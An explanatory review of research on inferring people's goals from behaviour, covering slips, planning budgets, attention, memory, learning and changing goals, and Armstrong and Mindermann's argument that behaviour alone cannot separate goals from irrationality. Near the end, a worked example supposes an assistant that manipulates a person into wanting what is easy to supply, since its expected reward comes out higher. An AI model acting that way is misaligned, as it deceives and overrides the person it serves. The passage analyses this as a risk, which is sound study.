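Someone who takes one step out of the house and turns back for her keys has probably made a mistake in carrying out her plan. If she walks all the way to the bus stop before turning back, it looks more like a failure to plan. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to explain how its test routes were designed to make one kind of mistake more likely than another. Its model extends Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' planner so that the person occasionally takes an action she didn't intend. She can also temporarily confuse her goal with a similar one, as when someone spelling "pear" with blocks starts to build "paer" and later corrects it.

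To test whether people reason this way about each other, they showed 20 participants 16 routes through the gem maze, paid them according to the accuracy of their guesses, and analysed the answers of 18. On one route, the person wasted a key on the first door to the red gem. Participants recognised the red gem as her goal as soon as the door opened, although they could see she would never reach it. The extended model made the same inference, while the noisy-rationality model shifted towards the yellow gem because it was the only gem still within reach.

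Across all the routes, the extended model's inferences correlated with the participants' judgements at 0.87. The model fitted routes with dead ends and backtracking poorly when it left out bad plans, and fitted false steps poorly when it left out slips. The version with both fitted the false steps slightly worse than a version with slips alone, since a model that allows for more kinds of mistake has more ways to misclassify a simple one.

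### How much thinking a person does

Jacob and colleagues infer a planning budget for each person or group directly. They average over the possible budgets:

P(action | goal) = Σ P(budget) × P(action | goal, budget)

Rerunning the planner for every budget would be slow, but many planning methods make this unnecessary. These *anytime algorithms* improve an answer step by step and can stop at any point. A search ten steps deep finds the answers for one to nine steps on the way, so the observer needs to run it only once.

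Jacob and colleagues first tested this on simulated people heading for one of five exits from a maze, with budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps. Their model predicted the next action correctly 44% of the time, compared with 20% for noisy rationality. It recovered the budgets almost perfectly, while noisy rationality showed no significant difference between the people. This was a favourable test, because the simulated people planned exactly as the model assumed. They attribute the remaining errors to the inferred values of the exits, so even a nearly perfect estimate of the budget did not guarantee an accurate estimate of what the people wanted.

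The advantage almost disappeared with real people. In a game where one player describes a colour so that another can pick it out, the model identified the intended colour 84.0% of the time when fitted by players' skill, compared with 83.9% for noisy rationality. When fitted by the difficulty of the round, it did slightly worse than noisy rationality, at 82.7% against 83.5%. In chess, it predicted 44.2% of moves, compared with 43.8% for an established method that adjusts how players explore possible moves.

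The inferred budgets were larger for stronger chess players, for people facing stronger opponents, and in games that allowed more time per move. An assistant could use such an estimate to decide how much help to offer, even if the estimate did not improve its predictions of the next move. However, everyone in the chess data was trying to win, so these results do not show that the method can separate an unknown goal from an unknown budget in real people.

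### What a person notices

A driver cannot think about everything on the road. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, start from a theory in which people plan with a simplified mental picture that contains only some of the objects around them. The worth of a picture is

value of acting on it − number of objects in it

Suppose a driver wants to overtake. A plan that considers only the car ahead is worth 40, because she may hit another car in the passing lane. Considering that car too raises the value to 90, and also considering a parked car at the roadside leaves it at 90. After subtracting one for each object considered, the three plans are worth 39, 88 and 87, so she does best to consider the two moving cars and ignore the parked one.

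Banerjee and colleagues add a bias for or against noticing each type of object. A driver from North Dakota may have learned to look out for ice, while one from southern California may overlook it. The probability of using a picture is proportional to the exponential of its worth plus the bias. The observer looks for the biases that make the driver's route most probable.

They use a simple grid world to show what can go wrong without this. A simulated driver earns 100 points for reaching a destination and loses 10 for hitting a traffic cone and 100 for hitting a parked car. Ice carries no penalty of its own but makes the car slide sideways 40% of the time. The driver tends to overlook ice, and over 100 trips it crosses two icy patches between cones about equally often.

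An observer that assumes the driver sees everything has to explain why she risks driving on ice. Banerjee and colleagues gave this observer the driver's true rewards and let it add bonuses for driving on ice and adjust the random error and the discount factor. Even the best fit matched her behaviour poorly. It produced a more erratic driver who sometimes never reached the destination, and who used one of the two patches but largely avoided the other.

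The experiment tried only a few kinds of bonus, so it does not rule out a reward function that reproduces the route. A separate reward for every square might fit better, but it would imply that the driver likes particular squares, and it would not help predict what she would do on a road with ice somewhere else. An assistant that recognised she had overlooked the ice could warn her about it.

Some biases are hard to detect because they seldom affect behaviour. In the overtaking example, a bias of −10 against noticing the car in the passing lane lowers the worth of the best picture from 88 to 78, still far above 39, so the driver keeps noticing the car. When Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers in the grid world, they could estimate biases about ice and cones well, but not biases about parked cars, which are too dangerous to ignore.

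They also simulated 215 drivers in ten traffic scenes recorded from real roads, and recovered three biases about the direction and movement of other vehicles from 12 minutes of driving per driver. The observer knew the drivers' goals. The method has not yet been tested on human drivers or used to estimate goals and attention together.

### What a person remembers

Someone looking for her phone may check places that seem to make no sense, because she has forgotten where she last used it. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models such a person as acting sensibly on what she still remembers. Its simulated user starts in the corridor of a T-shaped maze. A room at the bottom contains an object, and she has to go to the end of the T that has the matching object. At every step, she loses each memory of the object with probability θ.

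A user with perfect memory (θ = 0) looks once and goes straight to the right place. When θ is 0.4, a single memory has only a 22% chance of surviving three rounds of forgetting, so she looks several times before leaving. Looking on three successive steps would give her a 37% chance of keeping at least one memory. When θ is 0.7, she often sets off, forgets and comes back to check. When θ is 1, looking is useless, so she skips the room and guesses. Her goal is the same in every case, but an onlooker who saw her guess might think she didn't care which end she reached.

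To infer θ, the observer considers a range of values and, for each one, many versions of what the user might currently remember. It gives more weight to the values that make the user's next action likely. The average error in θ fell by 90% within 45 steps and was 0.0087 after 100 steps, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Zhu and colleagues then trained an assistant to choose between doing nothing, reminding the user what she had seen, and telling her where to go. Reminders carried a small penalty and directions a larger one. The assistant rarely interrupted users with θ of 0.3 or less. It gave moderately forgetful users both reminders and directions, usually just before they had to choose an end. For users with θ of 0.9 or more, it relied more on directions, because they would probably forget a reminder at once.

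Like the musical toys, this example shows why the cause of a failure matters to a helper. But the assistant knew the user's goal and the rule by which her memories faded, and it had only one number to estimate. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their memory model is probably too simple for real people.

### Situations that reveal a limit

Some tasks reveal little or nothing about a person's limits. Watching someone make toast, for instance, shows very little about how far ahead they plan. Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, therefore ask which tasks would reveal the most. They score each task by its expected information gain, or how much it should reduce the observer's uncertainty on average.

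In one task, a simulated person chooses a path through a branching tree. Each point on the tree hides a reward of −4, −2, 2 or 4, and she can give up 1 from her total to uncover it before deciding. An observer has to work out from five rounds whether she plans one, two or three steps ahead. With a tree two levels deep, all three planners behaved the same way, so the observer was right 33% of the time, no better than guessing. Accuracy rose to 69% with five levels and 72% with six.

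The deepest tree gave the most information on average, but it left one pair of planners almost impossible to tell apart, while the five-level tree separated every pair. When the observer also had to infer how many uncovered rewards the person could remember, accuracy was 88% with the five-level tree and 17% with the two-level tree. Shallower trees, usually with three levels, gave the most information per click, which would matter with human participants, who get tired.

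Calculating these scores exactly is slow, so Dubey and colleagues trained a neural network to approximate them. When inferring both limits, the network ranked the trees in the same order as the exact scores, but so did a rule of preferring the largest tree. The study shows that the choice of situation matters a great deal, but not yet that choosing it requires a sophisticated method. The simulated planners revealed their limits only on trees where those limits changed their choices, just as the merging drivers simulated by Chan and colleagues revealed how much they valued speed only when it changed how they drove.

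### Can a limit excuse anything?

An observer who can invent any limit on planning, attention or memory can reconcile any behaviour with any goal. Someone who never visits her mother might want to visit but keep forgetting, fail to notice how much time has passed, or never plan beyond the coming weekend. If the observer can find a limit for each goal that makes the behaviour equally likely, the behaviour gives no reason to prefer one goal over another.

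Bayes' rule makes it harder to justify a goal by assuming a convenient limit, because the observer averages over all the possible limits, weighted by how common they are. Suppose goal A explains what a person did if she has a planning limit that 40% of people share, and goal B explains it only if she has a limit found in 2%. If the behaviour has a probability of 0.5 when the person has the relevant limit and is negligible otherwise, its probability is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 under A and 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 under B, so it favours A by 20 to 1. But the calculation depends on knowing how common each limit is, and an observer who guesses those figures badly can infer the wrong goal.

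A proposed limit should also predict something besides the failure it was meant to explain. Jacob and colleagues inferred budgets from chess moves, and these increased with players' ratings and thinking time, which we wouldn't expect if the budgets were just an arbitrary excuse for mistakes. Alanqary and colleagues tested whether their model matched human judgements only because they had tuned it. It did better than the simpler models under nearly all the settings they tried. This is evidence against overfitting, but it concerns how people explain mistakes, not whether their explanations are true.

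Limits that produce similar behaviour in one situation may also produce different behaviour in another. In one of the simulations by Zhu and colleagues, forgetting rates of 0.4 and 0.6 both remained plausible for a while because they led to similar actions, until further steps favoured the correct value of 0.4. Similarly, planners that were indistinguishable in Dubey and colleagues' shallow tree could be told apart in deeper ones. These successes all depended on the observer considering the right kind of limit.

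In ordinary life, the most useful safeguard against explaining every choice by a mental limit is to check whether the same limit appears in the person's other decisions. Suppose an observer explains a man's smoking by saying that he never thinks more than a week ahead. He should then also neglect his pension and book his holidays at the last minute. If he does neither, a general inability to plan ahead is a poor explanation. The observer could still suppose that he plans well for money and travel but not for health. This is possible, but it needs its own evidence, because otherwise the observer could invent a limit to explain any choice.

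## People who are still learning what they want, or who change their goal

A person who plans well and forgets nothing may still choose differently from one evening to the next. Suppose a woman joins a film service and watches two comedies, a thriller, another comedy and then two more thrillers. An assistant that assumes her goal is fixed and her errors are random counts three of each and concludes that she likes the two genres equally. It would conclude the same from any of the 20 possible orders of three comedies and three thrillers, because it treats the order as random.

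Two other explanations take the order into account. She may be *exploring*. Her goal has always been an enjoyable evening, but she didn't know at first which genre would satisfy it, and had found out by the fifth evening. Or she may have *switched* goals. She wanted to laugh during a stressful week, though she picked a thriller by mistake one evening, and she wanted suspense once the week was over. Either way, a thriller is a good suggestion for the seventh evening, but later suggestions should depend on which explanation is right. If she is exploring, the assistant could suggest a western, which she hasn't tried yet. If she switched, she wanted the comedies at the time and may want them again.

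The viewer's history helps to distinguish exploration from a change in what she wants. She should explore less as she gains experience, and more again when something new appears. Someone who has watched both genres for years has little left to learn about them, so a sudden run of thrillers is more likely to mean that she wants something different.

### Watching someone learn

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* studies exploration formally. A learner makes a series of choices and sees the reward from each, while an observer sees only the choices and tries to infer the reward function. The paper gives results for two models of the learner.

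In one model, the learner's average *regret* approaches zero as she makes more choices. Regret is the value she loses compared with always choosing the best option. If a thriller is worth 1 to her and a comedy 0.6, choosing three comedies gives her a total regret of 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. The model assumes that her total regret after T choices is at most f(T), where f grows more slowly than T, but it doesn't assume any particular way of learning. If f(T) is √T, for example, she loses at most 10 over 100 choices and at most 100 over 10,000, so the limit on her average loss falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

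An observer can find good options for this learner by simply predicting that her favourite is whatever she chose last time. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, acting on these predictions loses at most 1 + f(T) in total. On the first occasion the observer has to guess, which loses at most 1. Every later prediction repeats her previous choice, so it loses exactly what she lost one step earlier. The total loss is therefore at most 1 plus her own regret.

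In the film example, suppose the observer first guesses documentaries, which are worth nothing to her, and loses 1. It then copies her last choice each time, picking comedy, comedy, thriller, comedy and thriller, and loses another 1.2. When the best choice depends on the situation, the observer copies what she last did in the same situation, and the 1 in the bound becomes the number of situations.

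This rule does about as well as the woman herself, but it doesn't show how much she prefers one genre to another. The paper proves that no method can learn this for every learner whose average regret goes to zero. Suppose she picks a thriller every evening from the start. She has no regret whether thrillers are worth 1 and comedies 0, or both are worth 0.5. Her choices are the same in both cases, so however long the observer watches, its estimate of what comedies are worth will be off by at least 0.25 in one of them. The observer can therefore choose a film for her tonight, but can't tell whether she would mind a comedy if the thriller cost extra.

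The paper's other learner is noisily rational, but she acts on her current estimates of the options' values, and these estimates approach the true values over time. Because β stays the same, she still chooses every option sometimes, even when she knows which is best. The observer can count her choices and look for the values that would produce those proportions. If the learner has watched 70 thrillers, 20 comedies and 10 documentaries, and β is 1, the inferred value of thrillers is ln(70/20) = 1.25 higher than that of comedies, which is ln(20/10) = 0.69 higher than that of documentaries.

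Her early choices distort these figures because she made them when her beliefs were wrong, but they become a shrinking share of the record. The paper proves a limit on the observer's total error, with one term for chance variation in her choices and another for her mistaken beliefs. If the errors in her beliefs add up to no more than about √T, the observer's total error grows at nearly the same rate, so its average error shrinks towards zero. This limit applies only once she has tried every option, and it is weak if she chooses some option very rarely. It also requires her remaining errors to be random, so the method would still misjudge the smoker who wants to quit.

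The paper makes two conjectures about this learner. Both concern how closely the choice probabilities implied by the observer's estimates match those implied by the learner's true values. The first is that some method can keep the total Kullback–Leibler divergence between them to a multiple of β√(AT), where A is the number of options. The second is that a similar limit holds when the best choice depends on the situation. Proving these conjectures would also give a guarantee about finding the learner's best option.

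### What the process of learning reveals

The woman who watches only thrillers is hard to read because she never tries anything else. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, show that someone who does explore can reveal how strong her preferences are, provided that the observer knows how she learns. One of their learners tries all the options in turn, and drops an option when its average reward falls behind the leader's by

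2 × √(2 ln T / n)

where n is the number of times she has tried each one. This threshold shrinks as n grows, so she drops a much worse option early and a slightly worse one late. With T = 1,000, a woman who gives up comedies after 100 films of each genre probably values them about 0.74 less than thrillers. If she gives them up after 400, the difference is about 0.37.

The observer does need to know the learner's method. Guo and colleagues describe a learner who chooses at random for a fixed period and then commits to whichever option did best. Her average regret falls towards zero, but the length of the trial period doesn't depend on how much the options differ, so the observer learns only which one did best. Guo and colleagues also prove that even when the observer knows the method, its expected error about an option can be as large as 1/(16√n), where n is the expected number of times the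 learner tries that option. People who quickly give up on things they dislike therefore do well for themselves but reveal less about how much they dislike them.

A learner can also reveal more than an expert. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, imagine two buttons that deliver an apple or a banana. If the buttons have no effect on which fruit arrives, an expert knows this and presses either one, so her choice reveals nothing about her tastes. A learner who presses the left button, gets an apple and presses left again has shown that she likes apples, because she reacted to the result. When the buttons work reliably, the expert's choice reveals more than the learner's.

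Giles and Chan then tested what happens when the observer mistakes a learner for an expert. They used a small grid world with 25 possible reward functions, and observers started by giving each one a probability of 4%. After 181 attempts by a simulated learner, an observer who assumed that her behaviour was stable gave the true reward function a probability barely above 4%. Observers who knew that she was learning but had one setting of her learning rule wrong usually did much better, often giving the true function 20% or more. The inferences of the observer who assumed stable behaviour were worst for the learner's earliest attempts, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse a task before researchers record them.

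Guo and colleagues try to recover the true values of the options. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, try to recover what the learner believes at the time, which guides her choices and may be wrong. They assume that she picks each option with roughly the probability that it is the best one, given her beliefs. If she is equally unsure about two genres, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for each, and picks thrillers 70% of the time, one version of their model infers that she believes thrillers are better by 0.21. If she picks them 99% of the time, the inferred difference is 0.93, and at 99.9% it is 1.24.

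Once she has nearly made up her mind, a difference of less than one choice in a hundred changes the answer by a third, so the method is reliable only while she is still exploring. It also needs a good estimate of her choice probabilities at each stage. In one of the simulations, the learner made between 500 and 2,000 choices before each update of her beliefs, which is more films than anyone would watch before forming a new opinion.

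### Helping while the person is still learning

An assistant can also act while the person learns. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) give the example of a robot helping someone who is trying out different ways to arrange a desk. A multi-armed bandit is a problem in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. In the assistive version, the person asks for an option in each round, the robot picks that option or another, and only the person sees the reward.

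Chan and colleagues prove that if a person asks most often for whichever option has done best so far, a robot can make the pair's average regret approach zero. The robot keeps trying every option, at longer and longer intervals, and otherwise picks the one she has requested most. These trials give her more experience of every option, so the average result she has seen from each approaches its true value, and she comes to request the best option most often. This works even if she would explore far too little on her own, as long as she can recognise what has gone well.

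A robot that treats a person as already knowing what she wants would not have her try options to find out whether she likes them. Suppose she knows that comedies are fairly good, and her first thriller happens to be poor. She then asks only for comedies, the robot supplies them, and she never discovers that most thrillers are better. Chan and colleagues prove that if a learner always asks for the option that has seemed best so far, and the robot always picks the option she has requested most often, then in some cases the average regret does not approach zero.

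They also found that a poor learner can be easy to help. Suppose every result is a success or a failure, and a person repeats an option after a success and switches after a failure. On her own she abandons even the best option whenever it fails, so her average regret never vanishes. But the robot can infer from each of her requests how the last round went, so it ends up with all the information she has and can play as well as the best possible player.

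In the experiments, simulated people played 50 rounds with four options, each with an unknown chance of success. Chan and colleagues trained neural networks to act as robots, each for one model of the person, and then tested each one with every kind of simulated person. The table gives the change in total reward compared with the person playing alone.

| How the person chooses | Robot with the right model | Robot that assumes she usually picks the best so far | Robot that assumes she already knows what is best |
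|---|---|---|---|
| Usually the best so far, with occasional random choices | +2.13 | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats after a success, switches after a failure | +3.75 | +0.94 | −1.97 |
| Each option with the probability that it is the best | +0.60 | +0.33 | −0.19 |
| Favours options she knows little about | +2.43 | +1.76 | +1.28 |
| Close to the best possible strategy | −0.71 | −1.09 | −1.50 |

Help from a robot that ignored learning was worse than no help for four of the five players. A robot with the right model helped everyone except the near-perfect player, who had little to gain and was hurt by the robot's imperfect training. With this help, the player who switched after every failure had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 that the best player had without help. A wrong model of learning sometimes worked, as the middle column shows, but the robot trained for the near-perfect player, for example,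 raised the switching player's regret by 2.21.

In a variant of the game, the robot could either choose an option itself or let the person choose. The trained robots tended to start by trying all the options evenly so that she could see what each was like, then let her choose for a while, and finally stuck with what she seemed to prefer. A robot that assumed she already knew her preferences skipped the first stage. These results show that modelling a person's learning can matter a great deal, but every person in the experiments was a program following a simple rule. The experiments also gave each option a fixed value, whereas an assistant that decides what a real person tries may change what she comes to like.

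### When the goal itself changes

An assistant that assumes a person's goal is fixed becomes more certain of it with each consistent choice, so it is slow to notice a change. Suppose it considers two goals, laughter and suspense, and expects the woman to pick the matching genre with probability 0.8. Each comedy multiplies the odds in favour of laughter by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each thriller divides them by 4. If the odds start even, after ten comedies they are 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. If she now wants suspense, she has to watch ten thrillers before the assistant considers the two goals equally likely again, and she would need more if she had watched more comedies.

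The usual repair is to allow for a small probability that the goal changes between one choice and the next. Before each new observation, the assistant calculates

P(goal now) = Σ P(goal now | previous goal) × P(previous goal)

adding up over all the possible previous goals, and then applies Bayes' rule as before. Suppose it thinks she switches with probability 0.1 each evening. After two comedies, laughter has a probability of 0.919. Before the third film this becomes 0.9 × 0.919 + 0.1 × 0.081 = 0.835. She picks a thriller, so the assistant multiplies 0.835 by 0.2 to get 0.167 for laughter, and 0.165 by 0.8 to get 0.132 for suspense. Dividing by their sum gives laughter a probability of 0.56.

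| Evening | Film | Probability of laughter, fixed goal | Probability of laughter, goal may switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Comedy | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | Comedy | 94% | 92% |
| 3 | Thriller | 80% | 56% |
| 4 | Comedy | 94% | 83% |
| 5 | Thriller | 80% | 45% |
| 6 | Thriller | 50% | 17% |

After six evenings, the assistant that assumes a fixed goal cannot tell whether she wants laughter or suspense, while the one that allows her goal to change infers that she probably wants suspense. The difference is greater after a long run of comedies. The second assistant's probability that she wants laughter levels off at about 96%, however many she watches, and two thrillers are enough to make suspense the more likely goal, at 72%.

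This flexibility can make the assistant overreact. If the thriller on the third evening was only a slip, the fall from 92% to 56% was too large. Assuming a higher probability of switching makes the assistant quicker to notice real changes, but also more likely to mistake slips for changes. The right probability depends on the person, and *Adapting Plans through Communication with Unknown Teammates* points out that nobody supplies it when an assistant works with someone new.

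### Teammates and cooks who change their minds

Sarratt and Jhala (2015), in *RAPID*, avoid having to know the switching probability. After each ordinary update, their method mixes in some of the beliefs that the assistant started with:

new belief = w × starting belief + (1 − w) × belief after the update

If two goals start out equally likely and w = 0.1, neither goal's probability can fall below 0.05, so a few observations can always make a goal that had seemed unlikely look likely. Someone still has to choose w, which Sarratt and Jhala did by trial.

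They tested it in a game called Cops and Robbers, in which two players must catch the same robber together in a maze. The assistant played one cop and had to work out which robber its simulated partner was chasing. One partner never changed target, another changed on the eighth turn, and a third changed at random, more often when its target was relatively far away. Each partner played 100 games in each of five mazes, with an assistant that used the mixing rule and with one that used ordinary Bayesian updating.

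The mixing rule detected changes significantly sooner than ordinary updating in six of the ten combinations of maze and changeable partner. In one maze, it took an average of 1 action to detect the change on the eighth turn, compared with 5 for ordinary updating. Counting the partner who never changed target, the team also finished significantly faster with the mixing rule in nine of the 15 combinations and significantly slower in one. But the mixing rule was sometimes less accurate. In one maze, with the partner who never changed target, its leading guess was the right robber 34% of the time, compared with 40% for ordinary updating. Sarratt and Jhala suggest that noisy behaviour can lead the rule to a wrong guess, as the stray thriller did in the film example.

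In a kitchen, an assistant also has to decide which earlier actions still matter when a person's goal changes. If a cook switches from a salad to a stew, the assistant should still count the vegetables she chopped, since they suit both dishes, but no recipe will fit if it also counts the salad dressing. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *I've Changed My Mind*, designed a robot that tracks several sets of past actions, each consistent with a single recipe. When the cook does something that fits none of these sets, the robot infers that she has changed her mind. It then discards her earlier actions, starting with the most specialised, until the remaining ones and the new action fit a single recipe.

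The robot also gets its next clue sooner by preferring steps that many recipes share, such as fetching a common ingredient. Because nobody repeats a step in this task, this leaves the cook with the more distinctive steps, which show what she is making.

Ghose and colleagues tested the robot with simulated cooks and 30 recipes, which gave 870 combinations of a first and a different second recipe. Some cooks kept to one recipe, some changed once without making mistakes, and others changed once and made a mistake on about one step in ten. They mainly compared the robot with a Bayesian method that included a probability of switching, like the one in the film example. This method infers the goal from recent actions and waits for informative ones. Two other methods chose actions that would reveal the person's goal, but assumed that it never changed.

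When the cooks changed recipe, whether or not they also made mistakes, the new method identified the second recipe sooner than the other methods, made its last wrong guess earlier and wasted fewer steps. When the cooks kept to one recipe, the new method and the Bayesian method both made their last wrong guess about halfway through, earlier than the other two. The Bayesian method neither sorted through past actions nor steered the cook towards informative ones, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to the new method's advantage.

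The researchers also ran a test with a real robot, in which one of them was the cook. The cook began a berry smoothie, then switched to a fruit parfait and put yogurt in a glass instead of the blender. The new method quickly detected the change, while the Bayesian method did poorly until the final step. This was a single demonstration, and the robot had a complete list of the possible recipes. *Intention Inference in a Dynamic Multi-Goal Environment* provides some evidence from human players. It reports that a Bayesian model was very good at inferring what they intended as they controlled a nurse in a simulated hospital, where new tasks and emergencies kept arising.

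In all these tasks, the assistant had to help with the person's latest goal. That is reasonable for a cook who would now rather have a parfait. But a dieter who abandons a salad for a chocolate cake may have given in to temptation, and it is less clear which goal an assistant should then serve.

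## Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from irrationality

A dieter who swaps a salad for cake has either changed her goal or failed to act on it, and an assistant can tell which only if it knows something about how she makes decisions. In most of the experiments described so far, researchers supplied that information by fixing the planner or giving the observer a short list of possible planners. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) conclude that without such information, an observer who knew all of a person's behaviour still could not determine their goal.

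### Four explanations for the snooze button

Suppose a man's alarm rings at half past six, and every morning he hits the snooze button until half past seven. Here are four possible explanations:

- He wants to sleep, and he does what serves that goal best.
- He wants nothing in particular, and hits the button out of habit.
- He wants to be up at half past six, but he is perverse and always does whatever serves his goals worst.
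- He wants to be up at half past six, but he is weak-willed. When the alarm rings, a few more minutes in bed matter more to him than the morning he had planned.

All four predict that he will hit snooze tomorrow, but they call for different help. An assistant should switch off the alarm if he wants to sleep, and get him out of bed if he is weak-willed.

An observer can extend every explanation to cover the alarm, even though a man who wanted to sleep would seem to have no reason to set one. Perhaps he enjoys waking up and dozing off again, or sets the alarm out of habit too. If he is perverse, perhaps he sets it because he hates alarms. The observer can explain any further behaviour in the same way.

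### The argument step by step

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a planner p and a reward function R, which together produce the policy π:

π = p(R)

They assume that the observer already knows the environment and the person's whole policy, which is what the person would do in every possible state. This is far more than any real assistant could know. The remaining task is to split the policy back into a planner and a reward function.

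Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. To prove this, it is enough to choose a planner that produces the policy whatever reward function it receives. The man who acts from habit has a planner like this, because he would hit snooze whether he wanted to sleep or to be up early.

Every pair of planner and reward function that fits the policy predicts exactly the same behaviour, so watching for longer cannot favour one pair over another. The formula for how probable the behaviour is under a given goal shows what is missing:

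P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

The sum runs over all possible planners, so the observer needs P(p), the probability of each planner before seeing any behaviour.

Suppose the observer thinks the man is equally likely to want to sleep or to be up, and that 69% of people plan perfectly, 30% are weak-willed in the morning and 1% are perverse. If he wants to sleep, he hits snooze unless he is perverse, so the probability of snoozing is 0.99. If he wants to be up, he hits snooze only if he is weak-willed or perverse, so the probability is 0.31. After seeing him hit snooze, the observer should therefore put the probability that he wants to sleep at 0.99/1.30, or 76%. If the observer instead thinks 39% of people plan perfectly and 60% are weak-willed, that probability is 62%. Watching him for a thousand mornings would not change either figure, because each kind of planner does the same thing every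 time, so the answer still depends on what the observer assumed about people in general.

Armstrong and Mindermann distinguish this problem from two older ones. The first is that multiplying every reward by ten changes no decisions, which is harmless because it doesn't change which outcomes the person prefers. The second is that a single environment may not reveal some preferences, but an observer who knows that the person plans perfectly can learn these by watching the person in other environments. When the observer doesn't know how the person plans, even watching them in every possible environment may not help. They compare this with the philosopher David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption.

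### What a wrong answer could cost

An assistant that can't identify the goal might still hope to find a safe course of action. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that it can't guarantee one. The result sets a minimum for the largest possible regret:

largest regret of π over all R ≥ ½ × largest regret of any policy over all R

Whatever policy the assistant follows, some reward function makes it at least half as bad as the worst mistake possible.

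Suppose the assistant must either switch off the man's alarm or pull off his duvet. The right choice is worth 1 to him and the wrong one −1, so the largest possible regret is 2. If the assistant always makes the same choice, its regret could be 2. If it tosses a coin, it achieves 0 on average, so its regret is 1 whichever goal he has, and no other policy has a smaller worst-case regret.

Negating a reward function R negates the value of every policy. For any policy, the regret under R plus the regret under −R therefore equals the gap between the best and worst policies under R, so at least one of the two regrets is half that gap or more. Behaviour alone cannot rule out either R or −R, so an assistant that relies only on behaviour cannot guarantee a smaller regret. This is a worst-case bound, but an assistant that correctly assumes people rarely act to minimise their own reward will do much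 better on average.

The ambiguity can also give an assistant a reason to manipulate people. If someone buys a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement, an observer could conclude that she wants it or that the advertisement overrode her preferences. Suppose an assistant can either leave her alone, for a reward of 10, or manipulate her into pursuing something easy to supply. Manipulation gives a reward of 9 by her real reward function, but would give 200 if whatever she then pursues counted as what she wants. If the assistant assigns a 1% probability to her wanting whatever she pursues, the expected reward from manipulation is 0.99 × 9 + 0.01 × 200 = 10.91. This is more than 10, so the assistant manipulates her. Armstrong and Mindermann find it very plausible that cases like this exist.

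### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. This principle does not rule out absurd explanations of behaviour, even one as seemingly contrived as a man always doing what he least wants. Armstrong and Mindermann treat an explanation as a planner paired with a reward function, and measure its simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the pair. By this measure, three absurd pairs are among the simplest explanations of anyone's behaviour.

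| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the man |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: produces his policy whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything | He wants nothing, so nothing could help him |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever he does in each state, 0 for anything else | He wants to do exactly what he does, so he never makes a mistake |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever he does in each state, 0 for anything else | Everything he does is what he least wants to do |

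Each of these *degenerate* pairs consists of little more than the policy. Suppose the shortest program that produces a pair fitting the man's behaviour is a million bits long. Adding an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function turns it into a program for his policy. A few more instructions turn the policy into one of the pairs in the table, for example by attaching a reward of zero. If these additions take 200 bits, no degenerate pair needs more than 1,000,200 bits, so each is almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits his behaviour, whichever pair that is.

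Preferring simpler explanations also fails to separate a person's true reward function from its exact opposite. If we put a minus sign in front of the reward function in the correct pair, another inside the planner cancels it. The weak-willed man who wants to get up is then described as wanting to stay in bed, with a planner that weakly pursues the opposite of what he wants. This description predicts the same behaviour and is only two minus signs longer, or perhaps no longer at all, since an instruction to find the worst option is as short as an instruction to find the best.

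Armstrong and Mindermann also consider some ways to exclude these pairs. Requiring a simple reward function doesn't exclude the indifferent pair, whose rewards are all zero, and requiring a simple planner doesn't exclude the greedy one. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would still allow a mixture, such as one that treats the man as indifferent on weekdays and greedy at weekends. Preferring programs that run quickly doesn't exclude the indifferent planner either, because it takes hardly any longer to run than the policy.

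### What is proved and what is not

The theorem that any reward function can fit any policy and the bound on regret are proved without relying on any measure of simplicity. The results about simplicity depend on the programming language, because the language determines how long a program is. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the correct pair and every other pair takes a million symbols. Program lengths in two languages differ by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large, depending on the languages.

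Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which short programs can reverse a sign, apply a planner or build a degenerate pair from a policy. Under this assumption, they prove that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum length and that the reversed pair is about as long as the correct one. Ordinary programming languages seem to qualify, although nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable in general.

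The remaining step is a conjecture that the correct pair is substantially longer than the degenerate ones. The argument needs this step because favouring simpler pairs could otherwise pick out the correct one. A standard way to turn simplicity into probability is to halve the probability for every extra bit. If the correct pair were the shortest description of the man's behaviour, and each degenerate pair were 200 bits longer, the degenerate pairs would have negligible probability.

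Armstrong and Mindermann give several reasons to believe the conjecture. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct pair would have to specify the size of this bias for every product and person. People's judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures and individuals, and their assessments of their own values can depend on the order of the questions. Thinkers have also studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to derive goals from behaviour.

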